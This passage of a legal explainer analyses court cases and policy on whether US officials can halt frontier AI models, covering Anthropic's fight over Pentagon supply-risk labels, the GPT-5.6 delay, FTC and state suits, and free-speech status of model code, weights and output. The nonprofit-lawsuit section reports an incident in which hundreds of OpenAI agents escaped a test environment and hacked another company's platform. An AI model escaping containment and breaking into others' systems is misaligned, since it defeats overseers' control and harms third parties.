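The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors, but argued that Hegseth's post was not a final decision that a court could review. Lin disagreed because Hegseth had written "effective immediately", called the decision final and never withdrawn it. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions.

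The formal designation relied on a statute, section 3252, but Lin held that Anthropic did not fit its definition. She read the statute as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. She reasoned that if stubbornness and public criticism were enough to make a company an "adversary", the statute would hardly limit the Secretary.

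Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. He stated that conclusion, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered an alternative. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

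Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary. Michael had produced the justification one business day after Hegseth announced the decision, and the files contained no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had seen Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the dispute. The explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Lin compared this with the census case, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived reason.

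Under a separate APA provision, the judge ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Claude, including the Treasury and the State Department. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won on that claim because they had not clearly made a final decision.

### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using the company's products. Lin rejected this claim. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), alleging that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not enough to make a constitutional claim. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws only "in passing", and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he has over the agencies' purchases.

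The loss made little practical difference, because the free-speech and due process rulings already prevented agencies from carrying out Trump's order. But it shows a limit to the comparison with *Youngstown*. Truman took control of private steel mills, whereas Trump told his own agencies what not to buy. An order to stop selling a model to the public would be much closer to Truman's seizure.

Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's directive, and to issue a permanent injunction against the agencies. The government wanted the designation to stay in force while it corrected any mistakes, as happened with Hesai. Lin refused because Hesai had won only on procedure, while the Pentagon's case against Anthropic also failed on substance. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else.

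### Why the D.C. Circuit would not suspend the other designation

Two weeks after Lin's March injunction, a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them unanswered, deciding only whose interests would suffer more in the meantime.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover. But it regarded them as "primarily financial", since Anthropic had not shown that the designation had stopped it from speaking. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The court weighed these losses against the military's choice of AI supplier during an armed conflict. The judges thought suspending the designation would force the Pentagon to keep dealing with a company it no longer wanted,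 either directly or through contractors.

The two courts considered different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order against all dealings with defence contractors, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Washington case concerned only the exclusion from Pentagon work. Lin also considered whether the measures were lawful, and treated the punishment of speech as an injury in its own right. She did not think her injunction interfered much with the military, because it expressly allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers.

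The panel left open the possibility that Anthropic could win later. It sped up the case and asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin had treated the same factual point as decisive in March.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld it

Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May 19 argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the *Changji Esquel* opinion on export controls, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

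Katsas relied on the broader wording of section 4713, which he read as covering a supplier that "manipulates" a product without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the outcome depends on "what Anthropic does", whatever its reasons. Anthropic denied having a remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

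Henderson thought "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so require deliberate deception. Her reading seems better because, on the majority's view, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests has arguably manipulated it so as to deny a function, and the statute would then cover every developer with safeguards. But the majority has a fair textual point, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute used "adversary".

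The judges also disagreed with Lin about free speech. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had focused instead on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands. That criticism is harder to separate from the contract dispute, but it is also what Michael complained about in his memo.

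The majority held that any error in failing to warn Anthropic was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent the company its supporting materials on March 19, considered its reply and refused on June 3 to reverse the decision. It also held that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. That urgency is a little hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's schedule, which allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, although replacing software across the military takes time even when the reason is urgent.

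The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic are no longer in effect.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to narrower threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour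 of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

An appeal from Lin's final ruling would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government appealed her March injunction there, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal from the August order seems to have been reported by early December.

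### What carries over to a public shutdown

Neither statute lets the Pentagon stop a company from offering a model to the public. But Hegseth's original post might have come close to having that effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic depends on cloud companies to run Claude. If those companies had obeyed the ban on "any commercial activity", Claude could have lost its servers. The government's concession that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban is useful to any developer whose suppliers come under similar pressure.

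Both courts also treated the Pentagon as a customer with a right to choose its suppliers. That was the main reason the D.C. Circuit gave in April for refusing to intervene. The government would lose this advantage if it ordered a company to stop serving other customers, because it would then be restricting their purchases. It could not rely on the *Pickering* test either, since its lawyer conceded at the July hearing that the test does not cover actions outside contractual relationships.

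The D.C. Circuit's comments on the technology would help the government more. If judges accept that a model is unpredictable and that its developer can change it with each version, they may also accept an official's prediction that its safeguards will fail. But the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to do something. A finding about that risk is not evidence that a model would refuse too little, which was the fear about Fable in June.

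Lin's criticisms of the four-page memo would matter less in an export-control case, where the APA does not apply. A retaliation claim does not depend on the APA because it rests on the Constitution. It also lets a judge look beyond the agency's files, as Lin did when she considered sworn statements from Anthropic's staff. For a developer facing an export letter, proving a retaliatory motive may be the best way to get a judge to examine the facts.

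But few developers will have evidence as good as Anthropic's. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter, it could have cited the February posts and its own tests of competitors' models. Singling out a company that officials had recently attacked suggests a bad motive. Still, officials acted within a day of Amazon's warning about a flaw, which gave them an explanation unrelated to anything Anthropic had said. The government might well have persuaded a judge that it would have sent the letter even without that motive.

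Evidence of inconsistency would also be weaker. Lin found it telling that the government wanted to work with a company it called a threat. In June, by contrast, Commerce let selected American institutions use Mythos while Fable stayed offline. Officials can let trusted customers keep a model without contradicting their fear that it will reach foreign spies. They would have more trouble explaining why they restricted one company's model but left equally capable ones on sale.

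## Can a release be stopped by official request, consumer law or a private lawsuit?

Officials can ask a developer to hold a model back without citing any statute. If the developer agrees, there is no order to challenge in court, and the delay can start the same day. The White House did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026. A judge can issue a binding order under consumer law or in a private lawsuit, but someone has to prove a case first. By early December, no judge was known to have halted a frontier model in either kind of case.

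### What the June executive order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners.

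Trump cited no specific statute in the order, and he disclaimed any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless saw it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer can decline to take part.

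The 30 days cover only the period before the model goes to trusted partners, so the order sets no limit on how long officials may ask a developer to keep it from everyone else. The framework might set one, but the administration has kept it secret since reportedly finishing it in early August. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

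### The delay of GPT-5.6

On June 24, while Fable was offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

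OpenAI opened a limited preview on June 26 and told the government who was taking part. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

Officials made this request before the framework existed, and it went further than the order. Under the order, the government asks developers for early access and help in choosing early partners, but it does not ask them to keep a model from the public afterwards. OpenAI's agreement was the only legal basis for delaying GPT-5.6.

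### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic.

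Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

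None of these commitments lets the government stop a release, but a company that advertises an audit it never carried out, or a safety standard it does not follow, may be deceiving its customers under consumer law.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to a licence requirement. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The June export order against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused. The Center also worries that officials working in secret could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving its competitor's.

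The administration answers that the companies are volunteers, and it can cite the disclaimer in the June order. At the signing of the accord, the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The developers have not complained much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order (Fortune, 2026), but that was before Commerce restricted Fable.

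The Center's argument is persuasive for GPT-5.6, because a company that waits for approval is in practice asking for permission. But the evidence comes mostly from one launch, and OpenAI has not said publicly that anyone threatened it. A real licence would also give developers more protection. The APA ordinarily requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing the licence, with an exception for urgent risks to public safety. Anthropic's sources said the government had raised no objection to Fable before its launch, but the lack of objection did not protect the company three days later.

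De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that it is reasonable to review models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but objects to the lack of rules. Under export law, the government has long published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its own tests classified. She proposes doing the same for AI, with a right of appeal and a deadline after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.

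### When a request becomes coercion

The First Amendment bars officials from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it mentioned in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and their publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that this system of informal censorship was unconstitutional, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

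The Court applied the same rule to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if proved, would be coercion. They considered Vullo's wording and tone, her power over Lloyd's, whether Lloyd's understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. She remained free to criticise the NRA and to try to persuade companies to drop it. In 2025 an appeals court still dismissed the damages claim against her because it thought the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

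The request to OpenAI is a borderline case by these standards. The government had just shown that it could take a model offline, which gave OpenAI good reason to take the request seriously. But public accounts of the request describe no threat, and a judge would want to see what officials wrote or said to OpenAI.

A developer would also have to show that officials were suppressing speech. In both cases the officials disapproved of a message, whereas the officials who approached OpenAI were apparently worried about hacking. If releasing a model is not expression, *Vullo* may not help. Suing under the APA instead would also be difficult, because it generally allows lawsuits only over final agency action, and a request that a company may refuse is usually not final.

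### Who could sue over a request?

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury a court could remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' messages. The plaintiffs could not connect a particular official's pressure to the removal of their own posts. Because they wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials' pressure was likely to lead to the removal of their posts again.

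Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have found it easier to prove the cause, since Altman publicly attributed the limited launch to the government's request. But the restriction lasted about two weeks. After that, a customer would have needed evidence that officials were about to delay another model it planned to use, because the justices in *Murthy* were unwilling to guess about future pressure.

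OpenAI could easily have shown its own injury. But a company that depends on the same officials for contracts, export licences and approval of its next model has good reason not to sue them. Courts are unlikely to review informal pressure, mostly because those with the best claims prefer to cooperate.

### What the Federal Trade Commission must prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

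The FTC can ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction while it pursues its own case if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. The judge then weighs the FTC's chances of winning and the interests on each side. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), an appeals court ruled against the FTC in a case about conduct that had ended five years earlier, because the FTC had not shown that the company was about to do it again. A developer that had already repaired a flawed safeguard would rely on that decision.

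An unfairness case against a model could succeed even if criminals did the immediate harm. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the same appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel company whose weak security had let hackers steal customers' card details. But the FTC would have to show that the model's dangers outweighed its benefits to harmless users. If it proved only that the developer had exaggerated the model's safety, the natural remedy would be an order to stop exaggerating, not to withdraw the model.

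Judges can act on FTC requests within days, and sometimes do in cases of plain fraud. The current investigation of AI developers is moving more slowly. On October 14 the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing materials, and the agency planned to make executives testify. The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is considering a deception case. By early December, it had not publicly asked a court to restrict either company.

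### Orders to delete models

The FTC has made several companies destroy models. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data that its diet app had collected from children. In both cases the company had obtained the data unlawfully, and deleting the models stopped it from profiting from them. The FTC did not have to show that the models were dangerous.

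The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a case about safety. Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the company agreed not to use such technology for five years. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020. All three companies settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have imposed these terms on a company that contested them.

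The FTC's case against Rytr, a small AI company, shows how easily the agency's view can change. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, and a 2024 settlement barred it from offering that service. In December 2025, after a change of administration, the FTC cancelled the settlement order. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. A developer accused of enabling hackers would cite that reasoning in its defense.

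If the FTC uses its own administrative process instead, the case goes to an administrative judge, then to the commissioners and often to a federal appeals court. The final order has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court refused to enforce an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" might be unenforceable for the same reason.

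### What California and New York can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model before deploying it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own plan.

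New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law lets an official order a model offline, though lawmakers in both states considered stronger measures. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unsafe deployment in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the law took its present form. California's law might still discourage a release if a company has promised in its plan not to deploy a model with certain abilities, but a $1 million penalty is small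 for a company of OpenAI's size.

State attorneys general can ask for much more under general consumer law. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and false claims about ChatGPT's safety. On September 28 he asked a state court in Highlands County to bar the company from developing models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

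Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI responded to the motion by saying it had paused training its most capable models. The company later said the pause began on September 20, before Uthmeier filed the motion, and ended on October 1.

### Federal efforts to displace state law

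In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that takes a federal statute, a valid regulation made under one, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. The administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws, and AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists that proposal as not yet enacted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

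SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the most vulnerable if Congress overrode state laws written specifically for AI. Florida relies on consumer law that applies to every business, and Congress would have to act more deliberately to override it.

Even without a new federal statute, OpenAI could argue that a county judge in Florida should not decide which models people in other states may use. The Constitution limits state interference with interstate commerce, and a developer cannot build a separate frontier model for each state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. An order restricting what OpenAI sells in Florida would probably survive this objection more easily than one restricting what it trains in California.

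### The lawsuit of November 12

Four nonprofits have asked a California court to stop most of the leading American AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco on November 12, 2026.

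Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

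California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The nonprofits object to five practices, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI as capable as people (artificial general intelligence) or far more capable (superintelligence)
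- deploying AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer might lose control of.

The hacking claim is the strongest because the harm has already happened and computer-crime laws forbid the conduct, although those laws usually require intent. No statute bans work on superintelligence, so the plaintiffs' challenge to that work relies more on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of many people.

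California courts have accepted public nuisance claims against manufacturers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use decades earlier, despite knowing it was dangerous. But the lead had already poisoned children, the remedy was money to clean up houses, and the case took 19 years from filing to settlement. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing, partly because it did not want judges to take over regulating products.

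The companies will probably argue first that the nonprofits have no right to sue. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to respond to the companies' models. That may be enough in a California court, because the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

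The companies' best objection is probably that lawmakers should decide. California judges can decline to issue an injunction under this law if it would draw them into complex economic policy, and freezing an entire industry seems a good example. The companies can add that the legislature chose transparency rules in SB 53 and the governor vetoed a stricter bill. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that SB 53 doesn't permit a company to create a nuisance, since in California a statute protects a business from an unfairness claim only if it clearly allows the conduct or bars the claim.

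A judge would also have trouble writing the order. "Superintelligence" has no settled legal definition, and the court would have to supervise research at five companies while developers outside the case, including those in China, carried on. A narrower injunction, such as one against testing agents on internet-connected systems without adequate containment, would be easier to justify and enforce, but it would not stop most releases.

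No defendant had responded by November 13, and no ruling seems to have been reported by early December. In a separate lawsuit, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business face the opposite accusation, that they illegally agreed to slow AI development.

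## What constitutional rights could a developer or its users raise?

A developer can usually bring constitutional claims even where the APA does not apply, and Anthropic won two before Judge Lin. Her free-speech ruling concerned the company's own public criticism, so she did not have to decide whether Claude's answers are speech. A developer fighting a halt would probably need a court to decide that question, and no appeals court seems to have done so.

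### Source code

The idea that the First Amendment protects software comes largely from lawsuits over export controls. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the export rules gave officials boundless discretion and applicants too few safeguards.

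That criticism would fit Lutnick's letter well, but *Bernstein* is not precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before a rehearing took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds courts in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. But it told judges weighing the government's reasons for restricting code to consider what the code can do.

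The Third Circuit took a narrower view in February 2026, when it upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, had challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give such files to people without a manufacturer's licence. According to the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the court created a five-factor test for when code counts as speech. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026) quotes the opinion as denying protection to "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use".

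In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict between the Third Circuit's approach and the Sixth Circuit's in *Junger*. Sixth Circuit courts consider what the code does after deciding that the First Amendment applies. Third Circuit courts can decide that the First Amendment doesn't apply because of what the code does, in which case the government doesn't have to justify the restriction on free-speech grounds.

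Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, because people read and discuss them. That protection would matter if officials tried to suppress AI research. It would help Anthropic little in a case about Fable, because an order to stop offering the model would leave the company free to publish its code.

### Weights

Mark and Scher reach the opposite conclusion about weights. They argue that engineers don't discuss a model's trillions of numbers one by one, and that nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. On this view, the numbers are instructions to a machine, much like object code. Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* as refusing protection to object code, but the panel left that question open, so the case supports their argument less than they suggest.

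Barthold (2026) takes the opposing view in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that developers make editorial choices, like those of a newspaper editor, when they create a model's weights by choosing training data, setting objectives and shaping guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some social-media platforms' decisions about which posts to show as expression. The fact that people can't read weights doesn't defeat this argument, because a ban on distributing a song would plainly restrict expression even though nobody can read the numbers in a music file.

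But unlike a music file, which reproduces a performance, weights produce text that nobody has written. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a fairly good claim, even under the Third Circuit's approach. A company that keeps its weights secret is hardly communicating through them, so the developer of a hosted model such as Fable would do better to base its claim on the model's answers.

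### Output

The leading decision on whether a model's output is speech is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. A teenager killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on free-speech grounds. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that the output of a large language model is speech. She also did not hold that it isn't speech, and the case settled before she had to decide.

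In July 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found no definitive guidance from the courts. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the widow of one victim has asked a federal court to reject it.

Opponents of protecting model output as speech argue that a model does not intend to communicate anything. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It compared free speech with copyright, which does not protect works that no human created. It also argued that protecting output would keep courts and legislatures from addressing harms specific to these models.

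Barthold thinks a rule that requires a human choice behind each output is wrong and unworkable. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without First Amendment protection, the government would have almost unlimited power over what AI may output. That worry is realistic, because if a model's answers are not speech, the First Amendment might not stop an official from ordering a developer to remove criticism of the president from them.

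Mark and Scher avoid the question of what a model intends by treating it as a tool. They argue that the user has something to express and does not lose her rights because software helped her write it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, similarly argues that output often reflects the user's own instructions. The lawyer Preston Byrne, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, goes further. He calls the user both speaker and listener, and doubts that Congress can control how ordinary people use language models at all. Thezvi replies that a government barred from regulating use would probably stop companies from training powerful models instead.

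The tool argument is convincing when someone asks Fable to improve an essay, but much weaker when an agent works alone for hours and sends commands to other computers. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit held that a program's signals to buy and sell currency futures were not protected speech, because the seller expected customers to obey them mechanically. A command that goes straight from a model to a server involves even less human thought.

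### The right to receive information

A developer can also rely on its users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the reader's rights rather than the Chinese publisher's. Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted over an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for every book in the shop, they would stock fewer, and the public would have less to read.

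Conway accepted part of this argument. She let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), though she would not yet call the output speech. Mark and Scher compare the output to the crash of a falling tree, which does not become speech just because someone hears it. Barthold would answer that words differ from a crash because readers can learn from them whatever their origin.

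An American user who lost access to Fable in June would be the best plaintiff. A foreign student also has First Amendment rights while living in the United States. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad cannot claim those rights, although Anthropic could assert its own right to communicate with them. The government would argue that Anthropic, rather than Lutnick's letter, cut off the American user's access.

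### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

If a judge accepts that a halt restricts speech, the outcome will depend heavily on which test applies. The hardest test for the government to meet is the rule against prior restraints. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused, 6–3, to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

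The government once met that standard before a trial judge. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the article. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed the government to seek an injunction against the release of nuclear weapons data. He also thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war. Later that year a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

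*Progressive* is therefore weak support for halting a model. No other court has to follow it, and no statute treats AI models the way the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb designs. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction comparable to a hydrogen bomb's. Officials can now cite real hacking incidents, but these did far less damage than a hydrogen bomb would.

A licence requirement faces a somewhat easier test. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide promptly, allow quick access to a judge and bear the burden of proof. Other cases require clear standards. Mark and Scher think Congress could design an approval system for AI that met these conditions. Lutnick's letter required a licence but set no standard or deadline, so it would almost certainly fail if the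 First Amendment applied in this way. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a post on the opinion blog speechmap, also objects to the settlement, because Anthropic and Commerce privately negotiated the safety filters that Fable returned with.

The government would prefer the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the war, and the Court upheld his conviction. It held that the government may restrict conduct that includes expression if:

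- the restriction is within the government's constitutional power
- it furthers an important or substantial interest
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression
- it limits expression no more than is essential to the interest.

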